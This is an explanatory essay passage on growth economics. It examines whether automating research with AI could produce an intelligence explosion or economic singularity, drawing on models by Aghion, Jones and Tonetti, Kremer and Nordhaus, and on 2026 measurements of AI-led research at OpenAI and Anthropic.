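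The need for computing power to run experiments is a related difficulty. Forethought simulates software progress with two inputs, the labor of AI researchers and the computing power for testing their ideas, and keeps the second constant. If both inputs have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, doubling the number of researchers raises research input by only 41 percent, and a software explosion requires r to be above 2 rather than 1. Existing estimates that count only staff may also attribute to researchers some progress that came from having more computing power for experiments. But better algorithms reduce the computing power that many experiments need. If this fell as fast as the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, each halving would let a fixed stock of chips support twice as many of both, and the threshold would return to 1.

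How much this matters depends on whether clever researchers can make progress with fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In one of their two specifications, labor can readily replace computing power. But in the other, research needs both in nearly fixed proportions, and a fixed stock of chips would stop the explosion whatever the value of r.

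Even an r above 1 may not be enough for an explosion if AI cannot yet do all of the research. In Tadepalli's model, people always do some of it, and their share has to shrink fast enough as the software improves. Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Efficiency improved fast enough in 56 percent of the draws and the range of automated tasks grew fast enough in 85 percent, but both happened in only 49 percent. Tadepalli does not treat the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor and the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments.

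Cunningham and colleagues try to measure today's loop, in which people still do much of the research. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks into one scale. In their calibration, AI progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or computing power if each additional point on the index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, though it has been rising, based on reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work. In a note from METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

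## Tasks that still need people, and other economic limits

People still do tasks that machines can't, both in AI research and in the rest of the economy. The elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) mostly determines whether a few such tasks are enough to rule out a singularity.

### A two-task economy

Suppose that making goods and doing research each consist of two tasks of equal weight. Machines do one task and people do the other. The number of people never changes, and the economy starts with one machine per person and then buys more. The feedback strength, γ, depends on how much an additional machine still adds to output and research. With K machines per person it comes to

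γ = r K^((σ−1)/σ)

The table shows γ when r is 0.32, the published estimate for the US economy.

| Machines per person | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 9 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 0.32 | 3.2 |

When σ is 0.5, the loop weakens as the economy gets richer, because additional machines add little output while people still have to do half of the work. When σ is 1, adding machines doesn't change γ, and only further automation can raise it. Machines would have to do about 76 percent of the tasks in both sectors to bring γ above 1, so a singularity is possible while people still do nearly a quarter of the tasks. When σ is 2, adding machines is enough to raise γ above 1, at about ten machines per person, without further automation.

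When σ is below 1, automation still raises the level of technology, but it raises growth only temporarily. Suppose machines take over half of all research tasks, σ is 0.5, and machines eventually become plentiful. Researchers can then concentrate on the remaining half, and the automated half no longer limits research. Research input ends up four times as large as it would have been without automation. With r at 0.32, technology eventually becomes 56 percent more advanced than it would have been, and its growth rate falls back to λn/β, where n is population growth. Aghion and colleagues point out that the same step would raise growth permanently if β were zero, as in Romer's original model.

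### Automating a little more each year

A series of one-time gains can add up to steady growth. In Aghion and colleagues' model of continuous automation, machines take over a constant fraction q of the remaining research tasks each year. People never run out of tasks, but they concentrate on fewer and fewer of them, and this has the same effect as adding researchers at a rate of q/(1−σ) a year. With λ at 1, technology grows at

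g_A = [n + q/(1−σ)]/β

For example, if the population grows by 1 percent a year, β is 0.8 and σ is 0.5, technology grows by 1.25 percent a year without automation. If machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, it grows by 3.75 percent. Growth is faster but still exponential, because automation raises research input by the same percentage each year.

The formula assumes that machines stay plentiful, but at the measured β of 3.1 they soon become scarce. If people make all the goods and the population grows at a rate n of 1 percent a year, automating more than about 0.24 percent of the remaining research tasks each year would make machines the scarce input. Technology growth then can't exceed n/(β−1), or 0.48 percent a year, compared with 0.32 percent without automation. Automating all of research at once would also lead to a long-run rate of 0.48 percent.

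Aghion and colleagues also model continuous automation of goods production, with a constant number of workers and no other technical progress. In their simulation, output grows steadily and machines end up doing almost every task, yet about two thirds of income still goes to workers. The reason is Baumol's cost disease. When productivity rises quickly in one part of the economy, its products become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as has happened with food. Spending shifts to whatever is essential and hard to improve, which here means the tasks that people do. If automation is too fast relative to investment, capital's share of income instead approaches 100 percent.

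### Automation that keeps up with growth

If σ is below 1, adding machines weakens the loop and automating more tasks strengthens it. The two effects cancel if the ratio of automated tasks to remaining tasks grows (1−σ) times as fast as the number of machines per person. If σ is 0.5 and machines per person grow by 10 percent a year, the ratio has to grow by 5 percent a year. This is much harder to meet during an explosion. If machines per person were growing by 100 percent a year, the ratio would have to grow by 50 percent a year, and faster the year after.

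Davidson and colleagues found that fast enough automation could offset bottlenecks. Aghion and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which automation kept up with the bottlenecks for 150 years while technology improved by a fixed 2 percent a year. Output growth rose at an increasing rate throughout, even though capital's share of income stayed constant.

A constant fraction of tasks each year is too slow to produce a singularity, but automation may speed up as technology improves. Tadepalli assumes that each 1 percent improvement in AI software raises the research input from a given stock of chips by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. With σ below 1, research input eventually grows only as fast as the scarcer of machine work and human work. With fixed numbers of chips and people, a singularity therefore requires both

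λη > β and λμ/(1−σ) > β

If λ and β are both 1 and σ is 0.5, a singularity requires μ to be above 0.5, which means each doubling of software quality must eliminate at least 29 percent of the remaining human tasks. An elasticity below 1 therefore doesn't by itself rule out a singularity. People still have tasks to do at every date before the singularity, but their share of the tasks shrinks to zero as it approaches.

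Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive a threshold in a different way. In their model, tasks require different amounts of computation, and machines can do every task below a limit that rises over time. They conclude in Proposition 11 that output becomes infinite at a finite date once machines do enough of the tasks in goods production and research. The condition is that γ exceeds 1 when the shares of automated tasks are used as the capital exponents. If β is 3.1 and the shares are equal in both sectors, the threshold is again about 76 percent.

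This seems to contradict Aghion and colleagues' result that gradual automation only raises the exponential growth rate. The results differ because Korinek and Suh, who generally assume an elasticity of substitution below 1, set it to 1 for this proposition. That keeps the mathematics manageable, but it also makes partial automation enough for a singularity.

People may also choose to keep some tasks for themselves. Korinek and Suh mention the work of priests, judges and lawmakers. They simulate a government that could allow full automation within 20 years but slows it from year 14 to make wages grow as fast as possible. The economy loses little output at first, but eventually loses almost all of the output it could have had.

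### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure how much the remaining human tasks hold growth back. They call the scarce tasks that limit output "weak links" and assume that σ is 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor lie between 0.3 and 0.7. They argue that σ should be lower than this elasticity, because firms can also respond to a shortage of labor by automating more tasks. They also point out that the share of US business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though a chip today has about 50 million times as many transistors as one in the 1970s.

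They asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in different decades. For US private business as a whole, the estimated automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. Combining this with productivity statistics, they estimate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs.

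Jones and Tonetti estimate that at least 87 percent of productivity growth since 1950 would not have happened if firms had used machines only for the tasks already automated that year, even if the machines had kept improving. Growth came mainly from moving more tasks from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. But the estimate depends heavily on ChatGPT's answers. If the true rate of automation was half as high, machines' measured advantage could be as small as 0.1 points a year, and the result no longer follows.

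The same framework gives a simple formula for the effect of making some tasks infinitely productive. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1 percent if σ is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti put the cost of all human cognitive work at a third of output. Automating all of that work with infinite productivity would raise output by less than a fifth if σ is 0.3, by half if σ is 0.5, and to 3.4 times its present level if σ is 0.75.

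These figures are low partly because they assume that people whose work machines take over do nothing afterwards. If those people moved to the remaining human tasks and were as good at them as the people already there, the number of workers on those tasks would double. With σ at 0.3, the gain in output would then be about 48 percent. Even if the stock of capital also doubled, output would rise to only about 2.4 times its present level.

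Jones and Tonetti then build a model in which new ideas improve machines, better machines automate more tasks, and automation speeds up both production and research. They run it with two sets of parameter values. In the first, AI continues the past pattern of private business. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry.

| | Private business | Computer industry |
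|---|---|---|
| Machines' annual advantage over people | 3.6 points | 9.5 points |
| Growth in the simulation | 2.5% by 2075 | over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Feedback strength | 0.95 | 2.06 |
| Infinite income | only if machines eventually do every task | before 2060, unless some tasks always need people |

With the private-business values, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above the level that steady growth would have produced. Over the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether 3 percent of tasks will always need people, which eventually leads to slow growth, or machines will eventually do everything, which leads to infinite output. Several decades of such data would not be enough to tell which path the economy was on.

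The feedback strength in the table plays the same role as γ, and 0.95 is too close to 1 to rule out a singularity. That figure assumes that capital's share of income settles at 36 percent, and at 38 percent the feedback strength would exceed 1. Jones and Tonetti's formula for that share gives 41 percent with the parameter values they list, which would make the feedback strength about 1.14. (They label the draft preliminary and warn that the numbers may change.) The result is just as sensitive to other inputs. By their rule of thumb, halving the rate of automation lowers the feedback strength to about 0.57 and long-run growth to 1.3 percent a year, whereas raising σ from 0.3 to 0.5 raises the feedback strength to 1.3, enough for a singularity. The more robust finding is that growth accelerates slowly when the feedback strength is anywhere near 1.

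### Unlimited intelligence and physical tasks

An explosion in machine intelligence might not cause an explosion in output. Aghion and colleagues illustrate this by dividing tasks into cognitive and physical ones. AI improves its own cognitive ability according to the power-law equation with a positive ε, so its intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date. But producing goods still requires physical work. If σ is below 1 and productivity at physical tasks barely improves, infinite intelligence raises output only to a finite limit.

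Such uneven progress has some precedent. Computers became about a hundred billion times faster between the Second World War and 2016, but economic growth did not accelerate. Power plants improved far less, and physics limits how much better they can get. By Carnot's theorem, a plant that heats steam to 600°C and releases waste heat at 20°C can turn at most about 66 percent of the heat into useful work. A plant that already reaches 45 percent can therefore increase its efficiency by less than half, even if AI researchers redesign it.

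A superintelligent AI could also do research on physical tasks. If productivity at those tasks improves at a rate that rises with machine intelligence, it becomes infinite too, and so does output. Aghion and colleagues model this case, but they also note that one could assume a fixed maximum for physical productivity. The choice between these assumptions determines whether output becomes infinite, and evidence about AI's cognitive abilities cannot show which one is right.

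Even with a fixed maximum, the economy could grow fast if robots could do all the physical work. As in the case where useful ideas run out, output would be finite at every date, but the economy could keep growing by building more machines.

### When AI only helps human researchers

Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, treat AI as a tool that makes people better at research. The number of researchers can grow only as fast as the population. In the simplest of their three models, AI raises λ by helping researchers avoid dead ends. Growth then accelerates without limit if the population grows and collapses if the population shrinks.

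Another of the models has two kinds of ideas, algorithms and general technology, and progress in each helps the people working on the other. Almeida and colleagues simulated five scenarios, all with λ at 0.8. A negative β means that ideas get easier to find.

| β, general technology | β, algorithms | Population growth | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.4 | 1% | growth settles at 1.6% and 5.2% |
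| 3.1 | 0.4 | −1% | growth settles at −1.6% and −5.2% |
| 3.1 | −0.4 | −1% | explosion, except from one exact starting path |
| −1 | −2 | 1% | explosion |
| −1 | −2 | −1% | explosion |

The negative growth rates look like a mistake. In the equations, people can add ideas but never lose any, so growth should fall towards zero, but not below it, as the population shrinks.

In these scenarios, growth explodes only when at least one kind of idea gets easier to find. Almeida and colleagues conclude that an explosion requires unlikely combinations of parameters and is not imminent. But in the model, growth also explodes when both kinds of ideas get harder to find, if the returns to research on the two kinds multiply to more than 1. The values in the first row give returns of 0.26 and 2, with a product of 0.52. The 2, for algorithms, comes from research on computer chips, for which Davidson and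 colleagues use an estimate of about 5. With that estimate, the product would be about 1.3, and growth would explode even though both kinds of ideas kept getting harder to find. It is unclear whether returns to chip research are a good guide to returns for algorithms.

In their remaining model, AI helps researchers combine existing knowledge. Growth surges and then slows as US population growth falls from 0.5 percent to −1 percent over the century. None of the three models includes AI workers that replace researchers, so the results don't apply to an economy that can buy research labor with its output.

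### Computing power for experiments

If AI researchers can't easily make up for a shortage of computing power for experiments, a fixed stock of chips limits how much they can speed up software progress. The formula for infinitely productive tasks also gives the size of this limit. If researchers and experiments have equal weight, unlimited researchers multiply research input by 2^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 2 if σ is 0.5, 32 if σ is 0.83, and 512 if σ is 0.9. Forethought's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses the middle case, in which software progress could become at most about 30 times faster. An elasticity σ only slightly below 1 would therefore rule out a singularity from software alone but still allow a very large acceleration. The formula assumes that σ stays constant over an enormous range of inputs, which nobody has observed.

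The main direct estimates of σ are still the two conflicting ones from Whitfill and Wu. The lower estimate, close to zero, accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. They warn that their data on research computing power and wages are limited, and plan randomized trials to get a better estimate.

Even if σ is 1, experiments could matter more than the earlier example with equal weights suggests. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing power a weight of about two thirds. With a fixed stock of chips, this cuts the effective returns to software research to about a third of what they would otherwise be, which puts them below 1.

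Besides better software that lets experiments run on less computing power, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) mentions three other ways around the limit: predicting the results of large experiments from small ones, choosing methods that need less computing power, and finding improvements that need no experiments. It is hard to know how much any of these would help, because AI laboratories have had rapidly growing computing power and little reason to do without it.

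The limit applies mainly to a software explosion on existing chips. In the economy-wide loop, output buys chips both to run experiments and to run AI researchers. If both double, research input doubles, whatever σ is. A shortage of chips can delay that loop, but it doesn't act like a shortage of people, because the economy can build more chips.

### Data

Cunningham and colleagues list a lack of high-quality data as a possible limit on AI capabilities. They also cite the opposing view that data need not become a bottleneck, because most progress in algorithms makes a given amount of data go further.

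Some data exist only after people or machines have done something, such as driving a delivery route, running a factory or treating a patient, so they can't come from the internet or from an AI system's own output. Suppose each unit of economic output generates a fixed amount of such data. The stock of data is then proportional to the sum of past output, much as the stock of capital is the sum of past investment. If neither wears out, data and capital eventually grow at the same rate, and the need for data does not stop the explosion in growth.

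That assumption is optimistic, since an AI system learns very little from the millionth trip along the same route. If useful data grew only with the square root of output, and research needed data and AI workers in fixed proportions, research input would grow half as fast as capital. This would halve the feedback strength, γ. If γ were originally 1.5, it would fall to 0.75, and there would be no singularity.

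Time can be a stricter limit than quantity. A laboratory can enroll more patients in a five-year drug trial, but it can't get the five-year results in one year. If some research needs such data, each pass through the loop takes a minimum amount of time, which in Ord's argument is enough to keep output finite at every date. Simulations might replace some of the waiting, but only where researchers already understand the process well enough to simulate it.

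### Profits that don't last

Firms pay for research because they expect to profit from the results. New products can take over the markets of older ones, a process economists call creative destruction. If AI made new products arrive in quick succession, each might earn profits too briefly to repay its development.

Aghion and colleagues model this with two-stage innovations. Machines can speed up the arrival of a new general technology, but people then have to develop a product that uses it. The firm that succeeds earns profits until the next product replaces its own. In this model, human research stops and growth falls to zero as the machine stage becomes instantaneous.

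That conclusion seems stronger than their own equations support, because in those equations a firm keeps earning while people develop the next product. Suppose profits are constant, the interest rate is 5 percent and the human stage takes two years on average. If the machine stage takes ten years on average, an innovation is worth 7.9 years of profit. If the machine stage takes no time, the innovation is still worth 1.8 years of profit. Losing three quarters of the reward would discourage a lot of research. But with fewer researchers the human stage takes longer, so the firm keeps its market longer, which makes research more attractive again.

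Aghion and colleagues reply that if machines could do both stages, the effect would disappear and growth could again explode. They also reply that if speeding up the machine stage costs money, nobody would pay to make it instantaneous once no people were turning the results into products. They concede that this second reply fails if AI makes the machine stage almost free.

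## Evidence from population history and from current data

No economy has yet relied on AI researchers, but for most of history people were an accumulable factor. More food kept more people alive, more people had more ideas, and better ideas produced more food. Trammell and Korinek note that, if population grows in proportion to output, this is the model for AI workers with people in place of machines.

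### Kremer's model of the distant past

The economist Michael Kremer worked out this argument in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). The amount of land never changes, so output is

Y = A L^(1−u)

where L is population and u is the exponent on land. Like Thomas Malthus, Kremer assumes that population grows when income per person is above subsistence and shrinks when it is below. Income therefore stays near subsistence, and better technology leads to more people instead of richer ones. Output per person is A/L^u, so L^u has to rise in proportion to A. If u is one third, a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports about 3 percent more people.

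In the simplest version, everyone is equally likely to have a useful idea, and each idea improves technology by the same percentage. This means that λ is 1 and β is zero. Technology grows at the rate θL, and population grows 1/u times as fast:

g_L = θL/u

The growth rate of population is proportional to population itself. This is the power-law equation with ε equal to 1, so population would become infinite at a finite date.

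Kremer tested the prediction on estimates of world population going back a million years and found that larger populations did generally grow faster. The table is a rough version of that test, combining older figures like Kremer's with modern UN estimates. If the simplest model were exactly right, the last column would be constant.

| Period | Population at start | Growth per year | Growth per billion people |
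|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BC | 4 million | 0.0045% | 1.1% |
| 1000 BC–AD 1 | 50 million | 0.12% | 2.4% |
| AD 1–1000 | 170 million | 0.04% | 0.3% |
| 1650–1700 | 545 million | 0.23% | 0.4% |
| 1800–1850 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.6% |
| 1900–1950 | 1.6 billion | 0.87% | 0.5% |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 2025 | 8.2 billion | 0.85% | 0.1% |

Up to 1970 the last column varies by a factor of about nine, while population rises 750-fold. This is a respectable fit for a one-equation model that leaves out wars, plagues and empires, but the fit is much better after 1650 than before. In the first millennium AD, population grew about a third as fast as in the millennium before, even though there were more than three times as many people. A curve fitted to the whole record hides this slowdown because recent growth is so much larger than earlier growth.

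Inventions were also spread far less evenly than the model assumes. Many came from small places in unusual periods, such as ancient Greece or Renaissance Italy, while much larger populations elsewhere contributed little.

### What the past implies about β

Kremer also considered versions in which the difficulty of research changes with technology. In the notation used here, technology grows at the rate θL^λ/A^β, and A is proportional to L^u, so the growth rate of population is proportional to

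L^(λ − uβ)

A singularity requires λ to exceed uβ, which is the condition that γ exceeds 1 with u in place of 1−α.

With λ at 1, Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1 and u at one third, the exponent is −0.03. The population growth rate would then have been almost the same in the Stone Age as in the 1960s, but it rose several hundredfold. So if Kremer's mechanism is right, something in this calculation was different in the past. Ideas may have been easier to find, or land may have mattered less than a u of one third implies. The number of people who could contribute to technology may also have grown faster than the population, as writing, printing and schools spread.

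This limits what history can show about AI. A loop with people in it may have been strong enough for hyperbolic growth, but that does not mean a loop with AI workers would be, because the research productivity of early farmers is poor evidence about that of a modern laboratory.

### Regions cut off by the sea

World population and its growth rate both rose over time, so almost anything else that rose over time could explain their correlation. Kremer's comparison of isolated regions avoids this problem. About 12,000 years ago, at the end of the last ice age, rising seas cut the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island between Tasmania and the Australian mainland. After that, ideas could hardly travel between these regions.

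If more people have more ideas, then among regions cut off from each other, those that began with more people should have advanced faster. Kremer had no population figures for the time when the regions separated, so he assumed that larger areas held more people. By about 1500, just as regular contact was resuming, the Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometer, the Americas about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03. The Old World had the most advanced technology, the Americas had cities and farming, and most Australians lived by hunting and gathering. Tasmanians had simpler tools than mainland Australians, and the people of Flinders Island had died out thousands of years earlier.

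The ranking fits the theory, but it has only five observations. The larger regions also had other advantages. Eurasia, for instance, had more wild plants and animals that people could domesticate, and Jared Diamond later based a different explanation on this in *Guns, Germs, and Steel*. A region with better crops would have had denser settlement and more advanced tools even if its larger population had contributed nothing to invention.

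### World output and a singularity in 2047

David Roodman, in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), fitted a hyperbolic equation to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. The equation includes random shocks, so output can stay above or below the curve for long periods. In the fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047.

Recent growth already looks too slow for that date. On a smooth hyperbolic path, the growth rate is 1/ε divided by the number of years left. A path reaching infinity in 2047 would have required growth of 3.6 percent in 2019 if ε were 1, and 7.1 percent if ε were 0.5. World output grew by a little under 3 percent that year. By 2026 the required rates are 4.8 and 9.5 percent, while the world economy has been growing at around 3 percent. A run of bad luck could explain the shortfall in Roodman's model, but the shortfall gets larger every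 year that growth does not rise.

The early data are a more basic problem. For most of the period, an estimate of world output is an estimate of population multiplied by an assumed income not far above subsistence. It therefore adds little information to the population series, which is itself partly guesswork because censuses were rare before modern times. The fit also depends heavily on these early figures. Without them, the record consists mainly of a single acceleration around the Industrial Revolution.

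Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that the data cannot distinguish smooth hyperbolic growth from a few separate jumps. Robin Hanson had proposed a series of such jumps in 2000, with one exponential growth rate for hunting, a faster one for farming and a still faster one for industry. Growth of this kind can keep accelerating without ever reaching infinity, and Hanson's series gives no date for the next jump. The same few data points are therefore compatible with a singularity in 2047 and with no singularity.

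### Friday, 13 November 2026

The best-known forecast of this kind has now run its course. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published a paper in *Science* with the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They fitted a hyperbola to estimates of world population over the previous two thousand years:

population = 179 billion/(2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to an ε of 1.01, almost exactly the value in Kremer's simplest model. The formula reaches infinity at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026.

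In 1975, the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner published a simpler version, which divides 200 billion by the number of years left until 2025. This gives 1 billion people in 1825, 2 billion in 1925 and 4 billion in 1975, all close to the actual populations. But it gives 8 billion in 2000, when there were about 6.2 billion.

The next table compares the 1960 formula with modern estimates.

| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions |
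|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4.1 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The formula gives a population of about 60 trillion one day before the singularity. The actual population on the date of the singularity was about 8.3 billion and was growing by less than 1 percent a year.

The forecast looked good for 30 years after publication, and population was ahead of the curve until the mid-1990s. But the growth rate had peaked at a little over 2 percent in the 1960s, and in the mid-1970s it fell below the rate that the formula required. The level of population therefore still agreed with the hyperbola for about two decades after the process behind it had stopped. The growth rate is the better place to look for a break in such a path, because the level responds much later.

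The original paper also gave a margin of error of about five years either way. This margin allowed for errors in the population figures but assumed that the hyperbola would continue to hold, so it did not account for possible changes in people's behavior.

### Why births stopped following income

The change in behavior was the demographic transition, in which a society moves from high birth and death rates to low ones. Death rates usually fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve, so the population grows faster. Birth rates fall later. Women worldwide had about five children on average in the 1960s and have a little over two today.

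Economists give several reasons why fertility fell. When more children survive, parents need fewer births to have the family they want. Higher wages increase the income parents give up to raise a child, especially where women have well-paid work. When education raises earnings, parents may prefer to spend more on each of two children than to have five. Contraception made it easier to limit births. Economists still dispute how much each factor contributed, but together they reversed the relationship Malthus assumed, so that beyond a certain income, richer people have fewer children.

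Kremer's fuller model includes this reversal. Population growth rises with income when people are poor and falls with income when they are rich. While technology improves slowly, population growth keeps up with it and holds income near subsistence. Once technology improves fast enough, income rises until people want smaller families, and population growth slows. The acceleration therefore eventually ends the feedback between population and technology, long before either becomes infinite.

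Since then, more output has meant more researchers only where societies have moved a larger share of their people into research. With AI workers, more output would again mean more researchers.

The historical record gives some support to the claim that a loop between output, researchers and ideas can produce roughly hyperbolic growth over a long period, but it does not support any particular date for a singularity. The loop broke because parents wanted smaller families, not because ideas or land ran out, so its failure is weak evidence that a new loop would meet a physical limit. Parents' wishes about family size have no direct counterpart in a decision to buy computer chips. The nearest equivalent is the saving rate, which would have to fall a long way to stop an explosion, for the reasons given earlier. However, few people in 1960 expected family size to end the hyperbolic trend, and a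 new loop might also break for a reason that few people now expect.

### Nordhaus's tests

If a new acceleration is under way, it should eventually appear in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, William Nordhaus (2017) worked out which statistics should change first and checked them for the United States.

Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labor and "information capital", and information capital improves quickly. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, production shifts towards information capital. Capital's share of income approaches 100 percent, and since the economy can produce more capital, the growth rate keeps rising. In a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10 percent a year, growth becomes extremely fast after about 70 years. Workers then receive only a tiny share of income, but their wages are growing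 faster than ever, at 200 percent a year by year 80.

Nordhaus models automated production with what Aghion and colleagues call Type I growth, so output is finite at every date. For practical purposes, he defines the singularity as the time when growth passes 20 percent a year.

| Prediction of the model | US data up to about 2015 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labor above 1 | close to 1, too uncertain to say which side | ambiguous |
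| Productivity growth rises | peaked in the 1950s, 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | positive |
| Capital rises ever faster relative to output | ratio fell slowly from 1960, then leveled off | negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | rising, though not for computers recently | positive |
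| Productivity accelerates outside information technology | no broad acceleration | negative |

The last test deals with the complaint that official statistics miss the benefits of digital technology. If statisticians underestimate how fast computers improve, industries that use computers should seem to become more productive for no visible reason. Nordhaus found no broad sign of this.

The two positive results are weak. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent when capital's share of income reaches about 80 percent. If that share keeps rising at its pace since 2000, the US would reach this level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share of all capital. Nordhaus adds that part of the rise in capital's share may come from housing or measurement error. But extending a trend in a straight line assumes that it will not accelerate,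 which is the point in question. The 2100 date is therefore better read as a measure of how slow the trend has been than as a forecast.

Nordhaus also tested whether consumers were spending a growing share of their income on products whose prices fall quickly, which would raise average growth towards the growth rate of those industries. Across 89 categories of US consumer spending since 1929, those with the fastest price declines slightly lost share, which lowered growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year. Even a strong effect in the other direction could not have produced a singularity.

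### The figures since then

Trammell and Korinek report that updating the analysis to 2025 does not change its conclusions. Growth is not rising, capital and labor still complement each other, and other forces can easily explain the modest increases in capital's share. The supply chains for robots and computers also show little sign that machines are starting to drive growth by producing more machines. Humlum and Vestergaard, whom they cite, found only modest productivity gains from language models.

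Recent figures fit this description. The world economy grew by a little over 3 percent in 2025 and the US economy by about 2 percent. Labor's share of income in the US nonfarm business sector fell further, to about 54 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics series began in 1947. This leaves about 46 percent for capital and everything else. If that share kept rising by about half a point a year, it would reach 80 percent shortly before 2100. This estimate has hardly changed with ten more years of data, even though AI went from a research topic to a mass product in that time.

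### Automation inside AI laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of their research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent over the same months, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

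Results varied widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded in 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed in 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Researchers also complained about the agents' judgment. Those OpenAI interviewed credited people with the main ideas they discussed for the model GPT-6 Astra, but said an AI agent had helped produce key insights for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

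Anthropic measures how much of its AI research and development is led by its model Claude. That share was 26 percent in August 2026, up from 1 percent or less early in the year. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. The measure weights each task by the human working time it would need, and it relies partly on Claude's own ratings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* reports that AI's share of approved code at the company was already over 80 percent by May. Writing code is evidently a much smaller part of research than it once seemed, or at least much easier to hand over to AI.

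Success rates and shares of work don't show whether research is going faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses this question directly. Over 11 weeks, a small team studied internal test results, staffing and computing power, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

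According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to AI assistance. But the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 if models from other laboratories are included. METR had no control group, and gains on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to research with vague goals.

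A simple calculation suggests that the figures for Anthropic are roughly compatible. If AI did 26 percent of the work without taking any human time, and the staff moved to the remaining 74 percent, they could do 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as much. If AI accounts for 80 percent of an increase in pace from 1 to 1.9, it raises the pace to about 1.7 times its original level. AI probably also helps people with the work they still lead, which could explain the difference, as could errors in either number.

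### Why 46 percent is not the automated share

In the explosion condition of Davidson and colleagues, f is the share of all human tasks that AI takes over, weighted by their importance in production. OpenAI's 46 percent is a success rate for tasks that researchers chose to delegate, so although it is far above the condition's 13 percent threshold, it does not show that the condition is met.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that tasks of two to four hours make up 30 percent of research work, that researchers delegate half of them, and that agents complete 46 percent of those. AI then does about 7 percent of all research work through these tasks. Including tasks of other lengths would raise the total, while accounting for time spent checking results and repairing failures would lower it.

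The success rate can also rise without any change in f. If researchers learn which tasks agents are good at and stop delegating the others, agents succeed more often but do less of the work. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks did change between March and October, so better models and better choices could both explain the increase. Researchers who trust a new model may also give it harder tasks, in which case f rises while the success rate falls.

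Agents' running time gives another estimate of their share of the work, but it is clearly too high. OpenAI's agents ran for 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, which would be about 85 percent of the work if an hour of an agent's time were worth an hour of a person's. Much of that time goes into failed attempts, or into experiments that nobody would have bothered with if a person had to do them.

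Anthropic's 26 percent is closer to f because it covers all research and development work and weights it by human time. But it includes human supervision and applies only to software research at one company. With returns to software research of about 1, it would add 0.26 to a sum that has to exceed 1. The 13 percent threshold assumes equal automation in the rest of the economy, where nobody has measured automation near that level.

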